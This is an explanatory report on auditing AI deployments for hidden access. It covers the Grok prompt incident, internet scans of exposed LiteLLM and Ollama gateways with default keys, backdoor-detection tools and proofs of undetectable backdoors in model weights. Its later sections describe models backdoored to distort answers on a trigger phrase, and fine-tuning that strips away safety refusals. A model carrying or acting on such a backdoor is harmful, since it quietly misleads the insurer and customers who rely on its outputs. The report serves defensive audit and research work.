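xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

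This was the second such episode in about three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too (The Decoder, 2025). So the company had a clear warning that one person could alter the prompt without permission, and an auditor could have tested whether this was still possible.

Auditors of conventional software often sample changes to a live system and ask for the approval behind each. At xAI, an auditor could have compared the prompt in use with the last approved version, or asked an employee to attempt an unapproved change under supervision. The supervised attempt is the better test here, because reading the review procedure would have shown only that it existed, and a sample taken before 14 May might have contained only approved changes.

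Outsiders can do much less, because the published prompts show what Grok is supposed to follow but don't prove that the same text is running on xAI's servers. Someone who could bypass the review might also change the running prompt without updating the public copy. The new monitoring team is more likely to notice such a change, although it can only work from Grok's replies.

The xAI incident was a misuse of ordinary administrator access, and it would be misleading to call that access a backdoor. Users can reasonably expect a company to be able to edit its own chatbot's instructions, and xAI says this edit broke its rules. A standard audit finding for undisclosed developer access would probably miss this incident, as it would miss a contractor who shared a valid login to Mythos Preview. Reviews of people's access rights and of changes to live systems fit these cases better.

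### Who reports incidents, and which ones

When an auditor finds a test account and the company closes it, there is no incident to write about. Published cases are therefore almost entirely failures, and they can't show how often audits work. McHire, for example, is not evidence that penetration tests rarely find old accounts, because a company whose testers had found one in 2020 would have had little reason to announce it.

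The people who describe incidents also have their own interests. SRLabs sells security reviews, and Rehme and colleagues end their article by offering help to companies deploying AI assistants. This doesn't make their account false, and the technical steps are believable. But they don't name the organisation, so outsiders can't ask it to confirm the account.

Companies usually want their incidents to look small. Paradox.ai's assurance that no other outsider used the test account depends on the company's own records, and on those records going back far enough. xAI is the only source for its explanation. LiteLLM gave far more detail than either, including decisions that reflect badly on it. But Jensen and Wang concede that some of the company's updates during the investigation were inaccurate or incomplete, and they published their corrected version only two days after the attack.

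LiteLLM accounts for two of the six incidents. It may be less secure than its competitors, but it is also very popular, anyone can search its code for flaws, and its maker publishes long incident reports. A gateway whose maker published nothing could have a worse record and not appear here.

Above all, the cases don't show how common these problems are. Rehme and colleagues call their work a routine review but don't say how many other assistants they examined. Debug mode could have been on in half the assistants they reviewed, or in only one out of hundreds.

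## How common is it? Internet scans and counts of leaked keys

Six published incidents don't show how many gateways accept a default key. Security companies have tried to find out by testing thousands of servers at a time. These scans can detect publicly known credentials, such as `sk-1234`, on publicly reachable servers, but they are little use for finding access methods that only the maker knows about.

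### How a scan works

A scan usually starts with a search engine for connected devices, such as Shodan or Censys. These services send a short message to every ordinary internet address, then exchange a few more messages with those that reply to identify the software running there. A researcher studying LiteLLM can search Shodan for every address where it has found the gateway, then send each one a harmless request with the example key, such as for the list of models. A gateway that returns the list is open.

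The search engines' listings include false entries and omit real services. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in their paper *Censys*, compared five search engines by checking whether the services they listed existed. They estimated that 92% of Censys's entries were accurate, compared with 68% of Shodan's. Shodan listed about 80% of the services found on the ten busiest *ports*, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, but only 10% of those found across all of the roughly 65,000 ports. All the authors work for Censys, which competes with Shodan, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

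Scanning services can also mislabel machines. Shodan listed about 216,000 machines as running CODESYS, a system for industrial controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600. Shodan had looked for replies on one port that contained the words "operating" and "system", which matched hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers. Similarly loose matching could inflate a count of AI servers.

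### Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways

In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on Shodan, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the published example key. The Hacker News reports that 191 of the 294 had no key set, so they would have accepted any key. The other 103 used the example key as their master key.

| Result of the test | Gateways | Share of all 3,074 | What an auditor would record |
|---|---|---|---|
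| No key set | 191 | 6.2% | Missing authentication |
| Published key in place | 103 | 3.4% | Example or default credential |
| Example key refused | 2,780 | 90.4% | Nothing, from this test alone |

Upgrading to version 1.82.0 would have helped the first group, but the second group needed a new master key.

Some of the 2,780 were probably open in another way. Shriki reports that a faulty login check on LiteLLM's MCP endpoint could be exploited on hundreds of internet-facing gateways, and a strong master key did not protect against it.

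Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, about 28 times as many. It thinks most were test systems or honeypot decoys, so the two counts can't be compared and there is no current figure for the example key.

Other data support Wiz's explanation. Censys (2026) found that LiteLLM's internet presence grew by 97% in nine months, which is fast but far short of 28-fold. The most common AI product Censys found in July was n8n, a tool for automating work between programs, with 113,926 servers. According to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026), that was more than twice as many as the next product. Censys therefore can't have seen more than about 57,000 LiteLLM gateways that month, which would make 85,000 real ones in August hard to explain.

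Decoys could have affected the February result too. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's decoy LiteLLM servers, and Zenity Labs recorded strangers trying `sk-1234` and other placeholder keys on LiteLLM's administrator routes. Anyone building a decoy has good reason to make it accept the key, so they can watch what the intruder does next. If 50 of the 294 had been decoys, the share among real gateways would have been about 8%.

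Applying the 9.6% to gateways in general would also be a mistake. Given how widely companies use LiteLLM, most gateways are presumably on private networks, which Shodan can't scan. Their operators may be more careful than people who leave a gateway on the open internet, or less careful about keys because they expect the network to keep strangers out.

Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from an alarming number. Still, its test is simple enough for a competitor to repeat, and 103 administrator keys that anyone could look up are a problem even if the percentage is a little off.

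### What other surveys counted as exposed

The largest survey comes from Censys, which sells tools for finding a company's exposed systems. It counted 267,915 addresses with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 the previous October (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The count covers 44 products.

Censys counts software as "exposed" if it is reachable from the internet. A server with a strong password and a second factor counts the same as one with no login, and Censys says that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable. The total also depends on how Censys counts. In a preview of the same report, Censys counted more than 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000 the previous October. Both figures were about a tenth lower in the full report, though the growth rate was almost the same.

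Some of that growth comes from one new product. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, had no control panel to expose until January 2026. By 7 April, Censys could see 85,478 OpenClaw control panels. The number had evidently dropped by July, when n8n had more than twice as many servers as any other product, but OpenClaw could still account for up to half of the nine-month increase. That share reflects one program's popularity and doesn't show that operators in general became careless.

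The security company Intruder went further and tested whether servers required a login. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, explains that the company searched public records of website certificates for names that suggested AI, such as those starting with "ai." or "llm.", and found about a million services to scan. The Hacker News (2026) republished the results in May.

| Product | Servers found | Open without a login | Approximate share |
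|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, which runs language models | 5,200+ | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow, which builds AI workflows | 300+ | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise, which also builds AI workflows | 2,650+ | 92 | 3.5% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

Intruder sent "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model and counted the ones that answered. This is good evidence of open access, because those servers ran a model for a stranger.

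Marr concludes that AI infrastructure is on average more vulnerable and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated. He gives no figures for the other software, and his own results vary greatly between products. An auditor who finds an Ollama server has good reason to expect security problems, but only about one in 500 Open WebUI servers lacks a login, if Intruder's sample is typical.

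He also thinks the Ollama problem is getting worse, because Cisco found only 18% of servers open in September 2025. That comparison is weak. TechInformed says Cisco found just over 1,100 servers through Shodan, whereas Intruder picked servers by name. The share of open servers could easily differ between the two groups even if nothing had changed between the scans.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and that only 2% had an "HTTP authentication gate". Some of the other 98% probably had another form of protection, because 98% being open to anyone would be hard to reconcile with Intruder's results. An HTTP gate normally means that the web server refuses the first request unless it comes with a login. Many programs instead show a login page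 to everyone and check the password afterwards, and vLLM answers some requests freely while requiring a key for others. A server of either kind could lack an HTTP gate and still protect anything sensitive.

### Four ways to count Ollama servers

Ollama shows how much the definition matters, because several companies have counted it.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, and an operator has to change one setting to expose it to the internet. It has no built-in login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that users have requested one since 2023, and that Ollama's founder rejected working code for it in 2024 and recommended putting a proxy server in front of Ollama instead.

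Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a count for a single day. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, covers 293 days.

| Servers included | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Every server that Censys recognised as Ollama | One day in September 2025 | About 21,100 |
| Every address where Ollama appeared at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
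| Servers that LeakIX found open without a login | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Servers with AI-sounding names that answered Intruder's "Hello" | Published by May 2026 | 1,652 |

The largest count is more than eight times the one-day figure, mainly because it includes servers that were online only some of the time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the addresses only once, and a core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. Internet providers also sometimes change their customers' addresses, so one home computer could be counted several times.

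LeakIX, which runs its own search engine for exposed systems, counted only servers that let a stranger in, so its count is the most useful of the four for an auditor. The count excludes any server behind a proxy with a login, so the 12,269 servers in it don't support LeakIX's claim that nobody follows the advice to add a proxy. Intruder's test suggests that many other operators took some precaution, because about two-thirds of the servers it tried did not answer.

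The companies also disagree about who owns these servers. LeakIX says they "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and points to big hosting companies, but the four it names account for only a third of its total. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and couldn't classify nearly a fifth by type of network. Ownership matters for the audit question because a student's open server at home, which wastes the student's electricity, adds as much to the count as one at the insurer, which could expose customers' letters.

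### Leaked keys are a different fault

Researchers can also search public code for keys to AI services. Many providers' keys start with a recognisable prefix, so a program can find them and then send a harmless request with each one to see which still work. This test is needed because public code also contains expired keys and made-up examples such as `sk-1234`, which looks like a key but doesn't work at a model provider.

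Even a perfect count of working leaked keys would not measure how common hard-coded keys are. A leaked key was private until somebody published it, as LiteLLM's staff did in May 2026. The product may be sound, every customer has a different key, and the owner can revoke the one that leaked. A hard-coded key is the same in every copy of the product, and customers usually have to wait for the maker to remove it. A rise in leaked keys could mean only that more people are writing programs that use AI, not that any product has become less safe.

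The exception is a provider key that a maker hard-coded into its product. A search of public code would find such a key but might not show whether it came from a product or from a customer's settings file.

Strangers can also use a key without seeing it. Intruder found 518 models on open servers that passed requests on to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the owner pays for that service, each prompt from a stranger adds to the bill. A search for leaked keys would miss all 518 because the keys stay on the server. Intruder also found chatbots that leaked their keys by displaying them in plain text.

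### Why hard-coded credentials fell in the rankings

MITRE ranks types of weakness by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe those vulnerabilities are. Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) fell from 22nd in 2024 to 35th in 2025. Judging by the ranking alone, makers seem to have got better at leaving them out.

Part of the fall comes from a change in how MITRE counts weaknesses. For earlier rankings, it mapped the labels on CVE records to a shorter list. Hard-coded passwords (CWE-259) and hard-coded encryption keys (CWE-321), which have their own CWE entries, counted towards CWE-798 in that list. In 2025 MITRE used the original labels, so records with the narrower labels no longer counted towards CWE-798, which would have fallen even if makers had shipped as many fixed passwords as before.

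The ranks alone don't show how much of the fall this explains. To find out, someone would have to add the narrower labels back in and rank the weaknesses again. A rank can also drop because other weaknesses became more common, so 35th place is poor evidence that the problem has shrunk.

The ranking has little bearing on AI gateways because it counts vulnerabilities in products, not the deployments that have them. A hundred companies running LiteLLM with `sk-1234` as their key would add nothing to it. MLflow's default password did get a CVE, but that is one record no matter how many servers still accept the password.

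### What a scan can't find

If the insurer's gateway accepts connections only from inside the company's network, it won't appear in any of these surveys. Durumeric and colleagues say that Censys never tries to reach machines behind a shared address or to get past a login. The insurer's staff, its contractors and an intruder who has broken into one laptop can still reach the gateway. An auditor connected to the internal network can run Wiz's test in a minute.

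Hosted services are a bigger problem for scans, which can find a provider's public web address and detect that it requires a key, but can't list the accounts behind it. A scanner that checked only for a login page would have passed McHire, despite its easily guessed test account.

A scan also detects only the kinds of access that the person running it knows to try. A scan for Juniper's firewalls in November 2015 would have found thousands of devices that required a username and password, but it would not have shown that some of them accepted a secret password. If an AI gateway has a password like that today, it is probably among the 2,780 that passed Wiz's test.

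Finding such a password usually requires studying the software itself. After its scan, Intruder installed and studied several AI products in a laboratory. It found fixed credentials in setup examples and installation files, and within a couple of days it had a way to run its own code in one popular project. Marr doesn't say how many products the team examined, so even this work doesn't show what share of products have fixed credentials.

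## Experiments on finding hidden access and on fine-tuning

An auditor can try `sk-1234` on a gateway in a minute because the key is public. Finding unpublished passwords is much harder. Researchers have built several tools to find them, mostly for routers and other small devices.

### Tools that search a program

Firmalice, from 2015, looks for ways around a login. An analyst marks a point in the program that only a logged-in user should reach, such as the code that changes a router's settings. Firmalice traces back through the code that leads there, then uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and works out what value would make the program follow a given path. For the D-Link router, a successful search would produce a request carrying the fixed user agent. But the analyst has to reverse-engineer the program to know which point to mark.

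Stringer, which Thomas and two colleagues published in 2017, needs less preparation. It lists the fixed text in a program and scores each piece by how important the comparisons with it seem to be. Wysopal and Eng had recommended a similar approach ten years earlier.

ROSA, the 2025 tool from Kokkonis and colleagues, runs the program instead of reading it. It relies on *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching what happens. Fuzzers normally watch for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't crash anything. ROSA therefore watches the program's *system calls*, its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. It works like this:

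1. For one minute, ROSA fuzzes the program and keeps an example of each new route that an input takes through the code.
2. It then fuzzes for much longer. For each new input, it finds the stored example whose route differs at the fewest points.
3. It compares the kinds of system call that the two inputs caused.
4. If one input caused a kind that the other didn't, ROSA flags the pair for a person to check.

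Suppose somebody adds the secret password "let_me_in" to a program that runs commands for authorised users. Wrong passwords all lead to an error message. The secret password takes nearly the same path through the code but ends by starting a command, and that difference makes it detectable.

### How well ROSA did

Kokkonis and colleagues collected seven real backdoors and added ten artificial ones. They wrote one of these, the "let_me_in" example, themselves, and a researcher outside the project planted the other nine in widely used open-source programs. They ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for up to eight hours per run, plus ten extra runs on one router. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs (87%), after about an hour and a half on average. The table gives the results for the real backdoors.

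| Program | ROSA runs that found the backdoor | Inputs to check by hand, on average | Stringer's result | Strings to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Link router | 10 of 10 | 9 | Missed | 113 |
| Linksys router | 10 of 10 | 1 | Missed | 0 |
| Tenda router | 10 of 10 | 2 | Missed | 290 |
| vsFTPd file server | 10 of 10 | 4 | Missed | 117 |
| PHP web server | 9 of 10 | 8 | Found | 573 |
| ProFTPD file server | 6 of 10 | 8 | Found | 314 |
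| Belkin router, standard starting inputs | 0 of 10 | 4 | Missed | 0 |
| Belkin router, tailored starting inputs | 7 of 10 | 5 | Missed | 0 |

ROSA found the D-Link string in 15 minutes on average, while someone guessing it from outside would face about 10⁴⁷ possibilities. Its fuzzer can split a long comparison into single characters and detect when one matches, so it can keep that character and move on to the next. With 37 possible characters and 30 positions, this takes at most 37 × 30 = 1,110 guesses in the ideal case. The method works only for someone who has the program and can watch it run.

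Stringer found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check, compared with about 7 inputs for ROSA. Stringer was much faster, often taking seconds, so running it first adds little time. Kokkonis and colleagues could not compare ROSA with Firmalice because Stringer was the only older tool they could still get to work.

Checking one of ROSA's reports took about two minutes, so the false alarms are quite manageable, at least on these programs. But all of the programs contained a backdoor, so the experiment is little help in estimating how many alarms an auditor would get on a program without one. Kokkonis and colleagues also chose the one-minute first phase after trying several lengths on the same 17 backdoors, which may overstate the results a little. With the worst setting they tried, 72% of the runs still succeeded.

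The Belkin router result should worry auditors. ROSA never found the router's backdoor when it began with the standard starting inputs for web servers. An auditor would have checked about four suspicious inputs, dismissed them all and passed the router. ROSA succeeded only when the researchers started it with bare requests for web addresses, where a backdoor is likely to be hidden. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never generated the secret input; whenever it did generate it, ROSA detected the backdoor.

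Kokkonis and colleagues left out the backdoor discovered in the compression software xz in 2024. It responds only to a message signed with its maker's private key, and a fuzzer has no realistic chance of producing that signature. ROSA's result of 17 out of 17 therefore doesn't cover a kind of backdoor that a capable attacker has already used.

### Services that no menu shows

In *Hunting the Ghost*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2020) searched for hidden services, a broader category than backdoors. They call a service "hidden" if an ordinary user who follows the instructions would never come across it. Their tool, IoTBolt, works out which requests a device's software will act on, collects those that the device's own web pages can send, and reports the rest.

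The researchers tried IoTBolt on the software of three D-Link devices. One router's pages could send 758 requests, and IoTBolt found further addresses that revealed sensitive details, including a password for joining the wireless network. It also found a table of 21 functions that none of the pages used, some of which could set new passwords. A second router had an address that ran any command sent to it. A camera turned on remote login if a certain file was present, and the researchers cracked its administrator password in two seconds.

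Three devices are too few to estimate how common hidden services are, and Dong and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also say that a hidden service isn't necessarily a vulnerability. But their method suits an audit well, because it compares what a product does with what its owner can see.

### What carries over to AI servers

An auditor could adapt that comparison to vLLM or LiteLLM fairly easily because both are open source. The auditor could list every endpoint in the code and cross off those in the documentation. Documentation is a better reference than web pages because most of an inference server's endpoints have no page. For a vendor's product that contains vLLM, the auditor would use the vendor's manual.

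ROSA would be harder to adapt. None of its test programs was an AI gateway or an inference server, and Kokkonis and colleagues list slow programs and complicated inputs among the usual obstacles to fuzzing. A server that runs a large model for each request is slow, but the auditor could perhaps swap in a tiny model, since the login code doesn't depend on the model's quality.

ROSA may also be poorly suited to detecting the harm that matters most on a gateway. It records the kinds of system call a program makes, but not what the program reads or sends. If a stranger used a secret key to read a claims handler's prompts, the program might make the same kinds of call as when a user requests their own records.

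No search of the code would have found McHire's test account, because somebody created it after the software was written. Nor would one find a master key that an engineer typed into a settings file. All these tools also need a copy of the program, so a customer of a hosted service can't use them.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A model can also contain a secret that isn't in any code. Suppose the insurer downloads a model that summarises letters well, but plays down the complaint whenever a letter contains a certain odd phrase. Whoever trained the model this way can influence its summaries without an account on the insurer's server. The phrase isn't stored as text, because training has spread its effect over millions of numbers in the model.

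This is a backdoor in the model, not a developer access path. The D-Link string gave a stranger control of the router, whereas the phrase changes one answer at a time. The phrase could still do serious damage if the insurer used the model to approve claims.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can reveal such a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. An honest company returns a model h. A dishonest one returns a model h̃ and keeps a secret key k. With the key, it can turn any application x into a very similar application x′ that gets the opposite decision:

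h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. The result has two versions, depending on what the bank can examine.

The company can plant a backdoor in any model of this kind if the bank can only send applications and read the decisions. The company builds in a check for a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An applicant who has paid for the service changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the check reverses the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one such application by testing. The xz backdoor applied the same idea to ordinary software.

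If the bank has the whole model, including its weights and training data, the proof is narrower. It covers only two simple types of model, each with a single hidden layer (one layer of calculation between input and output), while language models have dozens. The company follows the normal training steps on the normal data but chooses the random starting numbers in a special way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

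### Later replies

Later work has both extended and limited this result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to models with many layers. Their backdoor is a secret change that the trainer can add to any input, making the input quite different while barely changing the model's output. Even someone with unlimited computing power and all the weights would have little chance of telling the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

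The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues needs a first layer of random numbers that training never adjusts, and later layers that don't stretch or squeeze distances too much. Today's language models aren't built like that. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions for the case where the bank has the whole model, an attacker without the key can do better than the person who holds it. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out this weakness to them.

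Other researchers have extended the 2022 result to language models using a cryptographic method for scrambling programs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls that method impractical.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more encouraging conclusion for defenders about the most common way to plant a backdoor, which is to slip doctored examples into the training data. If a model can learn the backdoor's secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

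Kaneko tested this on four language models. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a hard rule, both sides did no better than guessing. The defender needs the weights and many inputs known to trigger the backdoor, but an auditor who had such inputs would already know that something was wrong.

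There may also be ways to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which works whether or not you can see the germs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for a few secret pairs. To get x + y, you pick a random number u and ask the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. The attacker can't predict which sums you will ask for. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. But the method depends on the simple structure of addition, and the paper's proofs cover only tasks with a similarly simple structure. Nobody knows how to do the same for a task like summarizing a complaint letter.

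### Scanners for real models

Some backdoored models can be detected despite the impossibility proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 language models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The planted models all gave a fixed output when given their trigger, which is probably the easiest kind of backdoor to find. The sample of clean models is also small, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

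Scanners of this sort look for a trigger, a piece of text that sets off the bad behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of one on 18 models whose bad behaviour was tied to a particular task instead. The poisoned models had a median score of 0.14 and the clean ones 0.17, so the score was no use for distinguishing them. The scanner also failed to extract the trigger from two models that had one. If the insurer's model played down every complaint about one kind of policy, without needing a secret phrase, this scanner would probably not flag it.

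Results can also depend on how the model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step than the models used to set the test's threshold. Rescaling the weights removed the false alarms, but an auditor who didn't know how a vendor had trained its model might not think to rescale them.

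### What an auditor could repeat

Once someone has found a hidden way in, proving it is easy. ROSA's output includes the input that triggered the backdoor, so a second auditor can send the same input and see the same result. This meets the standard for audit evidence described earlier, even though the search depended partly on luck.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a backdoor. ROSA found the ProFTPD backdoor in 6 runs out of 10. If two auditors each ran it once, the chance that they would reach the same answer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Running it three times would raise each auditor's chance of finding the backdoor to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But that figure comes from a program whose backdoor the researchers already knew about. Nobody can calculate it for a new product, and more runs might never have helped for the Belkin router with standard inputs.

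A standard finding should therefore be based on what the auditor observed, such as a request that opened an undocumented function. An audit programme can still require a search with a named tool, specified starting inputs and a minimum number of hours, and another auditor could confirm that it took place. If the search finds nothing, the auditor should report only that, without claiming that the product contains no hidden access.

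Backdoors in weights don't belong in the same category yet. Scanners detect some kinds and miss others, and an auditor usually can't tell in advance which kind to expect. If the category included them, a clean result on "hidden access" would be useful evidence about the insurer's gateway but very little evidence about its model.

### What well-meant fine-tuning can change

A fine-tuning endpoint lets customers change a model's weights. Providers advertise it, so it isn't undisclosed access, let alone a backdoor. But it gives anyone with access a lot of power over the model, and they can weaken its safety training by accident.

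In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a leading model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) credits them with the discovery and gives two newer examples.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The original model refused 87.0% of the requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only its medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

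The second example is closer to the insurer's business. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of generally harmful requests | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Refusals of requests that would break fair-lending rules | 8.3% | 0% |
| Answers that used traits such as sex or religion as a reason | 66.7% | 95.8% |
| Quality of credit decisions (score) | 0.341 | 0.524 |

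The general test showed a small drop, but the specialised one showed that the model had become worse in the area where a lender could break the law. The fall in refusals to zero was small, because the original model already refused almost none of these requests. The percentages would fit a test of only 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. The rise in biased reasons is stronger evidence. Seth and colleagues also make the repair tool that their paper presents, so they have an interest in showing damage for it to repair.

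The harm from fine-tuning varies widely between models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared a Llama model with two medical versions of it. On a measure of unsafe answers, the original scored 1.6, a version called UltraMedical scored 61.2 and the other version scored 4.8. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical families were less safe. The first study tested answers to high-risk medical questions and the second tested control of a robot carer, which could explain the disagreement. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's name or on somebody else's test.

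*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe simply by damaging it. It compared an ordinary fine-tune with random changes of the same size to the model's weights. The fine-tune raised the paper's measure of unsafe behaviour in Korean by 14.1 points, while the random changes made no detectable difference. In another experiment, fine-tuning a model to summarise news articles improved its summaries but also raised the same measure by 4.5 points. The insurer also wants to fine-tune its model on summaries, and better summaries would not show that the model was still safe.

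### What providers can check

Some customers use fine-tuning to weaken a model on purpose. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, list the existing defences: filtering the training file, testing the finished model, and moderating its answers once it is in use. They collected eight known attacks that had got past the defences on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and built an AI agent to detect them.

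The agent could read the training file and query the model before and after training. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of the eight malicious jobs and each of five harmless ones. With the best set of tools and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless jobs, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious jobs. A standard safety test alone caught 19.4%.

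This is real progress, but the result is sensitive to the threshold. There were only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same set of tools caught 6.2%.

Even the better figure would mean many false alarms for a large provider. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would flag about ten harmless jobs for every 1,000 it checked and catch the malicious one slightly more than half the time. A provider could reasonably use the agent to choose which jobs a person should review, but not to reject customers automatically. Some of the false alarms may also deserve attention, since the harmless jobs included some that had accidentally weakened the model.

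### What to ask about the endpoint

At the insurer, the auditor needs to establish who may start a fine-tuning job, who may put the resulting model into use, and what checks are made in between. The auditor can take the list of fine-tuned models in use and ask for each one's training file, approval and test results. If the insurer's policy requires a safety test after the last round of training and a model went live without one, that is an ordinary finding that another auditor could confirm.

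The provider's published safety results describe the model before the insurer changed it, so they can't replace a test of the changed version. The insurer needs to run the same prompts on both versions, including some from its own field, such as requests to turn down a claim because of the customer's religion. It can do this even with a hosted service, since the test only requires sending prompts and comparing the answers. It should keep the original model's answers, because the provider may retire that model before the next audit.

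## Would a separate audit category help? Standards, access and arguments

To report an open debug endpoint, the insurer's auditor needs a rule that the endpoint breaks. The insurer could write one itself, but a published standard would let auditors at different companies report the same problem in the same way. Three AI security standards are technically detailed enough to be worth checking.

### What the AI security standards ask for

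The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, contains 191 requirements for AI systems, each assigned one of three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI application, and OWASP thinks most systems in live use should aim for at least level 2. A companion wiki gives audit steps for every requirement.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is shorter and more general. Its 13 principles cover design through disposal, and it uses "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

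The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has separate audit guidelines for different kinds of company, such as those that train models and those that run platforms on top of them. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), this version also has 320 assessment questions and a new group of 13 controls on matters such as protecting a model's weights.

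The table compares what the three offer an auditor looking for developer access. Most of the AISVS column comes from OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, which is part of a draft, so version 1.0 may differ in places.

| Question | AISVS | ETSI | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company remove default credentials? | The draft has it remove secrets from code, settings and software images, but its list of secrets controls has no entry for defaults | Not named; the company must find suitable ways to secure its APIs | Auditors check how the company authenticates users, stores keys and replaces them |
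| Must it list developer interfaces? | The draft separates development from live systems and restricts administrators' access | It must list all its assets and how they connect, but the text doesn't name debug interfaces | Auditors check that security policies cover APIs and model endpoints |
| Must the provider disclose its own access? | The draft records who changed a model, which is not the same as telling the customer | Users must learn how their data is accessed, for example by employees or partners | Platforms must disclose other companies' access to personal data before it starts |
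| Is there a stated test? | Yes, in the wiki | In a companion document, TS 104 216 | Yes, in the audit guidelines |

None of these entries explicitly requires companies to remove default keys and switch off debug modes, but an auditor could still use the broader rules. A gateway that accepts `sk-1234` would fail ETSI's duty to secure APIs on any sensible reading. ETSI also requires companies to manage the risks of a new setting when they introduce it, so an insurer that turned on vLLM's development mode without considering the risks would be in breach. But the auditor would be reporting a missing risk assessment, and the insurer might respond by writing one and leaving the mode on.

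ETSI's disclosure rule is useful but loose. An outside company that developed the system has to tell the operator how users' data is accessed, so that the operator can tell its users. A provider could probably satisfy this with one sentence saying that authorised staff may view data for support purposes. The insurer would not learn how many staff have access or whether anyone has to approve it.

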